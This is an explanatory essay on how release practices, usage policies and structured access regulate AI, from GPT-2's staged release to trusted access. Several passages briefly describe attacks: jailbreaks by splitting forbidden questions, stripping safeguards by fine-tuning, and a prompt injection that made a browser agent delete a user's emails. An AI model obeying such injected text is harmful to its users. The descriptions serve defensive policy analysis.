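# Release practices and usage policies as the default regulation of AI

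## What are the industry norms that already govern AI?

Industry norms in artificial intelligence (AI) are the practices that most leading AI companies follow, and expect of each other, whether or not a law requires them. They determine who gets a new model first, what customers may do with it, how the company tests it and what the company publishes about it. Most are only a few years old. The first well-known staged release was in 2019, when OpenAI made its text generator GPT-2 available in steps. Some norms have since become legal duties in some places, but for many questions about advanced AI, a company's own practice is still the only rule.

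The *developer* of a model is the organisation that trains it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on one of their models is a customer. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. A model consists of a very large file of numbers, called its *weights*, and a much smaller program that uses them to turn a request into an answer. Training means adjusting the weights, often for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, until the answers are good enough. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can then run the model, and can also train it further, for instance so that it stops refusing certain requests.

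Many developers therefore keep the file and sell access through an *API* (application programming interface). The customer's software sends a request to the model, which runs on a server that the developer or a cloud provider controls, and receives only the answer. The developer can read the request, refuse it, keep a record of it, change the model overnight or close the account. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines an *open-weight model* as one whose weights are publicly available for download. Once users download the weights, the developer largely loses its power over them. The easiest route for oversight is largely lost too because, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out, there is no longer a company in which to place a supervisor.

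A *classifier* is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks the forbidden ones. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, says in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that jailbreaks work through the text of the prompt. For example, a user might split one forbidden question into several that look harmless.

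### The default regulatory landscape

Matthijs Maas (2023) groups company practices with statutes and treaties in *Advanced AI Governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of the research literature. He wanted to list the features of the world that determine which attempts to govern advanced AI are feasible or worthwhile. One of them is the default, or "business-as-usual", regulatory landscape, meaning the norms and laws that will apply to AI in the near term if nobody adds new ones.

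Maas divides AI governance into three parts. The first is industry norms, such as release practices for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). The second is existing general laws and institutions that may apply to AI, such as competition law, technical standards and treaties. The third is regimes written specifically for AI, which in 2023 were mostly still drafts or non-binding principles. I would not read much into the order, because the norms get a single line and the AI-specific regimes a long list. But including the norms matters, since a survey of statutes alone would miss most of what a developer did in 2023 before releasing a model.

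Maas gives two reasons for studying the default landscape. First, it directly affects how developers work, because a company deciding today whether to release a model does so under current practices and laws, not under a treaty that may exist in 2030. Second, it limits the room for new rules or, in his words, serves to "bracket the space" for them.

He states the second reason without arguing for it, but it is easy to imagine how it would work. A legislator who asks companies to do what they already do can use their terms and expect little resistance, while one who asks for something no company has tried will be told it can't be done. Even a weak existing practice lets opponents of a law say that the problem is already being addressed.

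Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue from the history of the internet that early choices about design and governance create lasting path dependencies. This supports Maas only by analogy, since their lesson concerns policymakers more than companies. A closer case is the *safety framework*, a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Companies began to publish these voluntarily in 2023, and according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the frameworks have informed binding rules in the European Union, California and New York. Here the norm made a law easier to write, so existing norms can help a new rule as well as hinder it.

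Maas's list is partly out of date. The EU has enacted the AI Act, which he listed as under development, and the US government has rescinded the Biden executive order he named. By October 2025, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) had more than 950 AI governance documents to map in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, though that total does not separate binding documents from non-binding ones.

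### Five kinds of rule

An industry norm can take several legal forms, and arguments about AI rules often go wrong because people confuse these forms. For example, they quote a company's promise as if it were a law, or a clause in a customer contract as if it protected the public.

| Kind of rule | Who sets it | Who can change it | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Nobody in particular; companies copy each other | Any company, without notice | Perhaps criticism from staff, rivals or the press |
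| Public commitment | The company, alone or together with others | The company that made it | Mainly damage to its reputation |
| Contract term | Usually the developer; large customers may negotiate | The parties, or the developer alone if the contract allows | A warning, loss of access or a lawsuit |
| Technical standard | A standards body, with industry experts taking part | The same body, when it revises the standard | Nothing by itself, unless a contract or law refers to the standard |
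| Law | A legislature, or an agency that it empowers | The same institutions; courts interpret the text | Fines, orders or court cases, depending on the law |

The same practice can pass through all of these forms. One example is *red teaming*, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weak points. GAO interviewed leading developers and found it among their common practices in 2024, along with benchmark tests and reviews by teams from several disciplines. By that finding, red teaming was a habit that a company had no obligation to repeat for its next model.

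Once a company publishes a promise to test its models, outsiders can compare its conduct with its words, but the company can still revise the promise. METR's *Published company policies*, a collection kept by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety framework since September 2023. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the February 2026 version dropped a promise to pause development if safety measures were inadequate.

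Joint pledges add publicity but little force. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six signatories that had published none by December 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says the weak point of such pledges is that they rely on self-reporting, with no outside check. *Beyond Training* (2026) is slightly less pessimistic about self-regulation in general, which it says is enforced through reputation, contracts and pressure between companies.

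Contracts are enforceable, but they mostly bind the customer. A *usage policy*, the developer's rules on what customers may do with a model, is usually part of the contract, so the developer can cut off a customer who breaks it. The policy generally doesn't help a member of the public who thinks the developer tested its model badly. If a large buyer insists on certain tests before it signs, such as red teaming, the developer owes those tests, but only to that buyer.

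A technical standard might specify how to run tests and record the results, but companies can ignore it unless a contract or law gives them a reason to follow it. The EU's AI Act gives them such a reason. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act relies on technical standards and codes of practice to turn broad requirements into concrete obligations, and that industry has a substantial role in shaping both. For instance, the code for general-purpose models calls on signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Companies still have considerable discretion over how to interpret and carry out their duties.

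Law can also make a company's own document binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but leaves much of the content to them.

### From the end of training to the first request

After a developer trains a frontier model, its staff may already be using it to write code or plan experiments before anyone outside the company has access. This is called *internal deployment*. The main norm at this stage is to protect the model's weights from theft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies and found provisions for this in eleven. Some frameworks go further. OpenAI's, for example, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the most dangerous level of capability, regardless of whether the company plans to release it. Companies make these commitments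 publicly, but outsiders can see little of how they carry them out.

Testing may have begun during training. Qiao and colleagues distinguish safety evaluation, which assesses a model's capabilities, vulnerabilities and possible effects, from red teaming, in which testers look for ways to misuse it or make it fail. The developer compares the results with its *capability thresholds*, the levels of dangerous ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model meets one of OpenAI's thresholds if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A careless test could miss some of what Heron can do and make it look safer than it is. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison address this problem.

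Next, someone has to decide whether to release Heron. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for stopping a release, and eight set conditions for stopping development. All twelve provide for some accountability, such as oversight by a board or an outside party, but under the frameworks the company still judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. The company also chooses how to release the model. Publishing the weights would give up most of its control over the later steps, so we will assume it keeps them and offers an API.

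The developer next chooses who gets access. It might open Heron to everyone at once, or it might prefer a *staged release*, making the model available in steps by size, feature, user group or country and learning between steps. It can also set up *trusted access*, a programme that gives vetted users a model, or functions of it, that the public cannot use. The decision to restrict access is often just a habit that the company can drop for its next model, but the conditions that the chosen users accept are contract terms.

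Every customer also accepts the usage policy. If a business builds a product on Heron, its contract with the developer normally requires it to keep its users within that policy. Those users may never have heard of the developer whose rules apply to them.

The developer publishes a *system card* with the release, a document describing its tests, the risks it found and its safeguards. Readers can expect a system card, but its contents are much less settled. Bommasani and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that the industry had not yet agreed on norms for transparency. The developers GAO interviewed in 2024 had given only high-level information about their training data.

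When a user types a first request, the product sends it through the API to the developer's server, where a classifier may check it before Heron answers. Heron may refuse if the developer trained it to refuse requests of that kind. Another classifier may check the answer before it reaches the user. The developer may also record requests and look for patterns across them, because someone can spread a jailbreak attempt over several conversations. If the developer finds a breach of the usage policy, it can block the request, warn the customer or close the account.

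## What did the staged release of GPT-2 try to do, and did it work?

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. Given a few opening lines, it could write a page or more that made sense, at least on familiar subjects and after a few tries. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019. At the time, AI researchers normally published their models so that others could check them and build on them. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model because people could use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or produce spam and abusive posts in bulk, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

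OpenAI staff also saw the decision as partly symbolic, according to Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with the people involved. They expected later models to be more dangerous and wanted the field to practise withholding models before doing so really mattered. This aim should be judged separately from the first, because OpenAI could set a precedent even if it failed to keep GPT-2 from anyone.

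### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May, along with the second model. In February, it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It planned to release a family of models from weakest to strongest and to study the effects of each before releasing the next. The models differed in their number of *parameters*, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Versions of GPT-2 with more parameters generally produced more convincing text.

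| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | A dataset of outputs from all four models, and a first analysis of how to detect them |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months, and a model contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text, and an updated report |

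(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and older accounts use those figures.)

Between releases, OpenAI gave four university research groups early access to the larger models, under a licence that barred them from passing the models on. The groups studied how readers respond to machine-written disinformation, how extremists might use GPT-2, what biases it had and how well software could detect its text. The dataset, with about 250,000 samples for each model and setting, let other researchers work on some of these questions without the model. OpenAI also looked for signs of misuse and kept track of who else was building similar models, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

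OpenAI could not take back weights once it had published them, so what it learned from the 355-million-parameter model could only affect its decision about the next model.

### What OpenAI learned

The best-known evidence came from a July 2019 experiment by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University. They showed groups of 125 people either a *New York Times* story about North Korea or a text that GPT-2 had generated from a two-sentence prompt. In one GPT-2 group, 72% judged the text credible, compared with 83% for the real story. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist presumably would.

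*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own report, describes a later round that compared the model sizes, with 200 readers for each. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 on a ten-point credibility scale, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, which OpenAI said made it more inclined to release the full model.

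That is reasonable up to a point, but a developer who compares each model only with the previous one can end up releasing the largest model through a series of small steps. Credible text is also not necessarily harmful. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the journal article that came out of the Cornell work, also tested whether the texts changed readers' opinions on foreign policy, and found that they had little effect.

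Detection went less well. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's texts, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a system in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. For example, on a website where a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, a detector that caught 95 of those but also flagged 5% of the human posts would wrongly flag 495 posts, so more than four in five of its flags would be false. OpenAI expected detection to get harder as models grew.

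OpenAI found no actual cases of misuse. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and a few people who said they planned to misuse it, but no working tools. It could not rule out that governments were secretly using the model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was possible by *fine-tuning* GPT-2, or training it further on selected texts, until it wrote propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and anarchism.

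I don't put much weight on the lack of observed misuse. People ran the released models on their own computers, so OpenAI had no record of their requests and could only look for signs of misuse elsewhere. Even a complete record showing no misuse could be explained equally well by staging having prevented harm or by GPT-2 never having been very dangerous.

### Objections and replications

Many researchers held the second view from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the response from academic language researchers within days of the announcement as largely negative. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention. The methods were indeed mostly familiar, and on one standard test of predicting Wikipedia text, GPT-2 improved the record only from 18.3 to 17.48 (lower is better).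 But the quality of its long passages was new, and that was what worried OpenAI. Shevlane points out that a lab in this position can hardly avoid being accused of hype, because when it says its model has a dangerous new ability, it is also claiming credit for a breakthrough.

Other critics thought that secrecy would harm the defence, which seems to me the best founded of the objections. Rowan Zellers led the team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that built GROVER, a similar model designed to write fake news. He told Shevlane that the biggest danger lay in withholding such models, because researchers could not then prepare for an adversary who had one. His team's results support him to some extent. A detector built from GROVER itself told the model's articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, while the best other detectors reached 73%. OpenAI's partnerships and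 dataset partly answered the objection, but only a handful of groups got the full model, and everyone else in the field had to wait until the public release.

The third objection was that withholding GPT-2 was pointless because others could rebuild it. OpenAI had conceded in February that some researchers could. It claimed only that its strategy would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to talk.

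In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full model and intended to publish it. He had used about 200 hours of his vacation and some $43,000 worth of computing power, which Google gave him. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, called him to explain the risks of misuse, but did not quite convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, then argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that the field needed a norm that lets developers take their time. Leahy immediately decided not to publish. His model turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's, but in an *Addendum* to his announcement he held to his decision, partly because someone might use his model as a shortcut to a better one.

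Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model on 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release. It performed slightly worse than the full GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost of training it at about $50,000 and argued that if two students with no experience in language modelling could do it, many others could too. In September, a team at the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model whose style users could control more easily.

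Google supplied free computing power for Leahy's model, the Brown model and GROVER. According to Gokaslan, Google wanted to show off its chips and asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. So the labs' norm of caution conflicted with the interests of a hardware seller that stood to gain from replication.

OpenAI's Clark replied in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone has to create them where none exist. OpenAI also said that it completed the plan in November, when larger models were already available, to provide a test case of the whole process. A senior member of the company admitted to Shevlane that the rival models had also contributed to the decision.

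Shevlane calls the result a partial success. He estimates that staging delayed malicious actors from downloading a model like the full GPT-2 by about four to seven months. The delay produced useful research but no reliable detector, so it is hard to say what it protected anyone from. Looking back in 2024, after he had moved to Anthropic, Clark compared the case to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By then, anyone could retrain the smallest GPT-2 for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

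### Who copied the practice

The staged release worked better as a precedent than as a delay. The GROVER team held back its largest model at first, though it sent copies to researchers who asked by email and published the training code. Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought the danger was exaggerated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for its colleagues. The chipmaker NVIDIA published the code for a model with 8.3 billion parameters but not the weights. Google and Microsoft also withheld language models in early 2020.

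Few of them seem to have been persuaded that GPT-2 was dangerous. Courtesy and fear of bad publicity played a part. Shevlane adds that a company can order its researchers not to publish, which a university mostly can't. This may be why the practice survived in companies, and it suggests that a release norm can spread without agreement about the risk.

Attempts to write the norm down made slower progress. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members included many AI companies, invited researchers and managers to discuss publication over dinner. The guests could not agree on whether companies should check papers for possible misuse before publishing them. That October, *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued for common rules.

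The most specific proposal came in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report from Stanford University, which suggested that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access. Under OpenAI's system, the developer chose its own examiners, who might worry about losing access if they published something unflattering. Having a board choose them instead would remove that worry.

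### From smaller models to narrower access

OpenAI did not repeat the staged release with GPT-3. The new model cost far more to train, so students could not afford to replicate it, and OpenAI did not publish its weights. From June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API to developers who applied for access, and it reviewed each product built on the model before the product could go live. OpenAI was now deciding which uses of a model were safe to allow, rather than whether the model was safe to publish. Of the release methods that Shevlane studied, API access gave the lab the most responsibility for the technology's effects on society. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021.

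Staged release had meant releasing weaker models first, but it came to mean giving a few people early access to the same model everyone else would get. This lets the developer test the actual model with early users, rather than guess its behavior from a smaller version, and withdraw access if something goes wrong. However, a few selected users may not behave like the public.

The advantages also last only as long as the weights stay private. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which treats staged release as one of six levels of access, gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2022 its developer, Stability AI, offered hosted access to the model and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

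OpenAI later developed the idea into a doctrine called *iterative deployment*, under which a developer should release gradually stronger models to a widening group of users. The reasoning is that real use exposes problems that laboratory tests miss, and that society adapts better to many small changes than to one large one. The GPT-2 plan had the same reasoning, but the need to learn, which was a reason to hold a model back in 2019, is often a reason to release one under iterative deployment. The doctrine works if mistakes are small enough to correct and the developer slows down when it finds them, but it offers little protection against a model that could do irreversible damage in its first week.

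### Is staging superfluous?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, doubts that staging in this newer sense matters much for preventing deliberate misuse of closed models. He argues that most releases barely advance the frontier, so there is no big jump in ability to spread out over time. And if a developer tests thoroughly for dangerous abilities, leaves a margin for error, and monitors requests for jailbreaks and other misuse, a gradual release seems unnecessary. He adds that no company appears to do all of this very well yet, and that staging matters more when they do it badly.

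The conditional part is almost true by definition, since if testing finds every danger and monitoring stops every misuse, there is nothing left for staging to catch. But a developer would struggle to know that it had reached that point, because its tests cover only what its testers thought of, and a narrow release is one of the few ways to find out what they missed. Stein-Perlman's own tentative advice allows for this. He suggests that developers first release a frontier model without offering fine-tuning or powerful software that lets it act on its own, or limit these to users they trust or can monitor closely.

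The argument also leaves out what other people could do with the time a staged release provides. Suppose a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and its developer reliably stops customers from exploiting them. The flaws remain, and judging by GPT-2, someone with weaker safeguards may have a similar model within months. The software's maintainers can fix the flaws in the meantime if the developer gives them the model first. Good testing makes this head start more valuable because it shows which models need one. Stein-Perlman himself expected staging to become more important once fairly small advances could enable catastrophic misuse, and restricted release returned in 2026.

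## What forms can a release take, and what does each let the developer control?

At every stage of the GPT-2 release, OpenAI offered the model as a download, so it could control only when it published and how large the model was. Developers have since released models in other ways. Irene Solaiman, who was first author on OpenAI's GPT-2 report and later head of global policy at Hugging Face, sorted release methods into six levels in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, based on models announced between 2018 and 2022.

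A *fully closed* model stays inside the company, which may show the public a few chosen outputs or never mention the model. A *staged* release widens access over time. With *hosted* access, people type requests into a website or app. An *API* also lets people test the model in bulk and build products on it. A *downloadable* model has public weights, and a *fully open* one also comes with its training data, code and documentation.

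*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the powers a developer keeps over a model it hosts. The table shows which of these powers remain at each of Solaiman's levels.

| Level | Examples | Can the developer watch use and block requests? | Can it patch or withdraw the model? | What can outsiders inspect? | What can outsiders alter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher | Yes, but only insiders use it | Yes | Only what the developer shows them | Nothing |
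| Staged | GPT-2, Stable Diffusion | Depends on the stage | Depends on the stage | Depends on the stage | Depends on the stage |
| Hosted | Midjourney, the first ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Answers to their own requests | Nothing |
| API | GPT-3 | Yes | Yes | Answers in bulk, sometimes more | Only what the developer allows, such as fine-tuning |
| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | No | Only for future downloads | The weights | The weights |
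| Fully open | GPT-J, BLOOM | No | Only for future downloads | Weights, training data and code | Everything, including the training process |

A developer has much less control over a model once someone has downloaded it. Meta took down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days, after people pointed out risks such as disinformation. If a model can be downloaded, its developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

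Staged release fits awkwardly into the list because it describes when a model is released, while the other levels describe the form of the release. Solaiman treats *gating*, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with several of the forms. Trusted access is a type of gating, and it works worst for downloads because any recipient can pass the file on.

Even with a hosted model, a developer's control depends on the records it keeps, and keeping records means users give up some privacy. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, although this policy has made its dealings with customers harder.

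### The case for structured access

The main argument for the middle levels comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). Shevlane starts from the fact that a model is both information, which people can copy and study, and a tool, which they can use. Earlier debates over publication were mostly about which information to withhold. He thinks withholding information can't separate good uses from bad ones, because people who know enough to use a model for one purpose can generally use it for others.

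His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft whose answers were often offensive. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate any text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them a fully working model.

Shevlane's alternative is to let people use a model while withholding the information behind it. This requires two sets of controls. *Use controls* govern who may use the model and for what, through the model's own training or through rules, vetting and monitoring. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from retraining or copying the model to get around the use controls. A developer needs both, because safety training is of little use if anyone can undo it by retraining the model.

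GPT-3 shows how the two work together. Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. Its software adds each user's question to a template with a few sample exchanges, including one where the chatbot declines to discuss politics, and sends the result to GPT-3. The company never holds the weights, so it can't retrain the model for something else. OpenAI can see the prompts, and could notice if the chatbot began answering questions on any subject. GPT-2 does not count as structured access by this definition, because OpenAI controlled only which files it gave out.

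Structured access is also possible for models that run on a user's own device. Some models have to run there. A self-driving car, for example, can't rely on always having an internet connection. Researchers have tried to protect on-device models by encrypting the weights or making a model break when someone retrains it, but Shevlane expects this to remain difficult.

### Power and independent research

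Shevlane himself raises the objection that structured access centralises power in AI companies, which decide who may use a technology and for what while also trying to profit from it. Solaiman adds that most large developers are in Western countries but people use their models everywhere, so a few companies can impose their values on users who had no say in those values.

Shevlane replies that governments could regulate access, as they already do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. He also doubts that publishing a model distributes power in the relevant sense, because each user can do as they like with it but gains no say over what anyone else does. The people who benefit most may be those who already have power, since an employee can't use a workplace surveillance system to monitor the boss.

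The point about freedom is correct, but many people want the weights because of that freedom. They want a model that no company can take away or change without asking them. The reply about governments depends on governments making such rules, and until they do, the developer decides alone. Toh and Jain would have national AI safety institutes or a standards body run the tiers of access instead. That would take the decision away from the companies, but those bodies could also refuse access for bad reasons.

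The objection that API access limits research is harder to answer. *Interpretability* research, which studies how a model works internally, often needs the weights, and someone testing a hosted model may be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter on top of it. Outsiders have still learned a surprising amount through APIs. The research collective EleutherAI, for instance, used its test software to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

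Developers can also retire hosted models. OpenAI generally gives customers at least six months' notice before retiring a widely available model, but reserves the right to do so sooner for safety or compliance reasons, and may retire a preview version with about two weeks' notice. Its remaining GPT-4o text models are due to shut down in the standard API in January 2027. After that, researchers generally won't be able to repeat experiments on them, whereas anyone who saved a downloadable model can test the same version for as long as they like.

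Shevlane suggests that researchers could send their analysis software to the developer, which would run it on the model and return the results, or that the developer could give trusted researchers deeper access. Both would help, but the developer would still choose who examines its model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and might not predict who would find something useful.

### Available is not the same as accessible

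In *Beyond Release*, published two years after the gradient, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that releasing a model makes it available but doesn't ensure that people can use it. Use also depends on resources (such as computing power and money), technical usability (such as a good interface) and utility (such as whether the model works in the user's language).

Cost can make an open model harder to use than a closed one, the reverse of what one would expect from the gradient. In early 2025, anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for free, but running even a compressed version on one's own machines took at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each. The uncompressed version with its longest inputs needed twelve. GPT-4 was closed, but customers could use it through the API for $10 per million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of input and $30 per million of output,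 which made it much easier for most individuals to use.

The interface also affects misuse. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, a talk about this work, Solaiman (2025) gives the example of a man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 after working on his plan with ChatGPT. Solaiman argues that ChatGPT's simple text box made it easy for someone without technical skills to use. This ease of use is also why so many other people use ChatGPT.

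The languages a model supports divide users in a similar way. The documentation for Llama 3.1 listed eight languages, while the comparison by Solaiman and colleagues gives about 70 for the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. These counts don't show how well each model handles a language. Supporting more languages also means more work for the developer, because it has to recognise misuse in all of them. Social media companies have failed badly at this in places where they had few moderators.

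This correction makes the gradient a better guide to who benefits from a release, but it doesn't restore any of the developer's control. High cost keeps out a hobbyist more reliably than a government or a well-funded criminal group. High cost also tends not to last. Other companies soon offered Llama 3.1 405B through their own APIs for about $5 per million input tokens. Developers can also train small models to imitate large ones, and some of those derived from DeepSeek's work could run on a personal computer.

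### Holding back a feature

A developer that hosts a model can also release it to everyone but withhold some functions, most obviously fine-tuning. Toh and Jain describe an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's safeguards through the developer's fine-tuning API, and Solaiman and colleagues point out that customers can weaken safeguards this way without meaning to. If the developer does offer fine-tuning, it can at least detect such attempts and stop them.

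A developer can also withdraw a feature, such as fine-tuning, and leave the model in place. In May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. In July it did the same for organisations that had not recently run a fine-tuned model, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will not be able to start new training. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI gives no reason in its timeline, so this may be a business decision rather than a safety measure.

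Anthropic's browser *agent* is a clearer case of staging for safety. It is a version of the company's model Claude that can click, type and fill in forms on websites. The main danger was *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to make the agent act against its user. In one test, a fake message about "mailbox hygiene" led Claude to delete the user's emails without asking.

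Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial with 1,000 paying users in August 2025. Attacks had succeeded in 23.6% of tests without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them, which the company considered too high for a general release. It blocked the agent from some types of sites, such as financial services, and made it ask users before taking risky actions such as purchases. In November, Anthropic released a new version with stronger safeguards.

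By August 2026 the agent was open to every paid plan and could act without approval for each step. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the company's original test succeeded against recent models, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic therefore switched to harder attacks from professional testers. Of the attacks that reached the model, 3.8% succeeded against Claude Opus 5 without the safeguards and none succeeded with them. Against Fable 5 with safeguards, 0.3% succeeded.

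Anthropic ran these tests itself, and real attackers will try things the testers did not. Still, the company named a specific problem, kept the group small while working on it, and expanded access after the results improved. It could also have switched the agent off at any point.

### Holding back a country

Developers can restrict access to a model by country through their terms of use or by blocking internet addresses from certain places. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), provides the best evidence on how often this happens. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and UK later than the US, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

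The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, with about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though businesses could use the model through the API from the start.

The dataset contains 68 delays and non-releases. This total seems to count the EU and UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 come to about 41 and 26. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. Products that handled images, audio or live video had more trouble than those that handled only text.

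In 2024, Meta planned to train its models on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram without asking them to opt in. Tech Monitor reports that the Irish data protection regulator, acting for its European counterparts, asked the company to wait. Meta paused the training and delayed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI. Euronews (2025) describes a similar dispute over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which became available in the EU after X promised to stop processing the disputed data.

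In both cases a regulator acted first, but often the only evidence of why a product is delayed is the company's own explanation, and companies have an interest in blaming laws they dislike. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, many European policymakers believe that companies delay products to make a political point. The difference between the EU and the UK fits either explanation. Their data protection laws are broadly similar, and GovAI attributes the gap to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification in the EU, but a company trying to pressure lawmakers would also have more reason to delay products in the EU than in the UK.

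GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but this finding is a weak guide to the Act's future effect, because the rules for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, after the data ended. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute) quotes John Lidiard, one of the researchers, who wants policymakers to take such delays into account when they write and apply AI rules. That seems reasonable, provided they also count what the rules achieve. Although delay is a drawback, stopping a company from using people's data unlawfully is part of the law's purpose.

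Other laws can have the same effect. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, for keeping its new assistant off iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple still planned to offer it there on Macs and its headset, so the restriction depends on the device as well as the country.

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. It restored worldwide access to Fable 5 about two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). GovAI thinks US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation is. For the first five months of 2026, it found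 no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in the EU or UK, but it found several models that companies had released only to selected organisations.

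## Why do selected users now get the most capable models first?

Trusted access became a regular way to release frontier models in April 2026, when some models had become good enough at hacking to worry their developers. Nearly all software has flaws. Those that let an attacker steal data or take over a machine are called *vulnerabilities*, and the code or method that takes advantage of one is called an *exploit*. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits used to require scarce experts. A model that can do both helps defenders repair software and attackers break into it, so developers tried to give defenders a head start.

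### From a closed list to a pair of products

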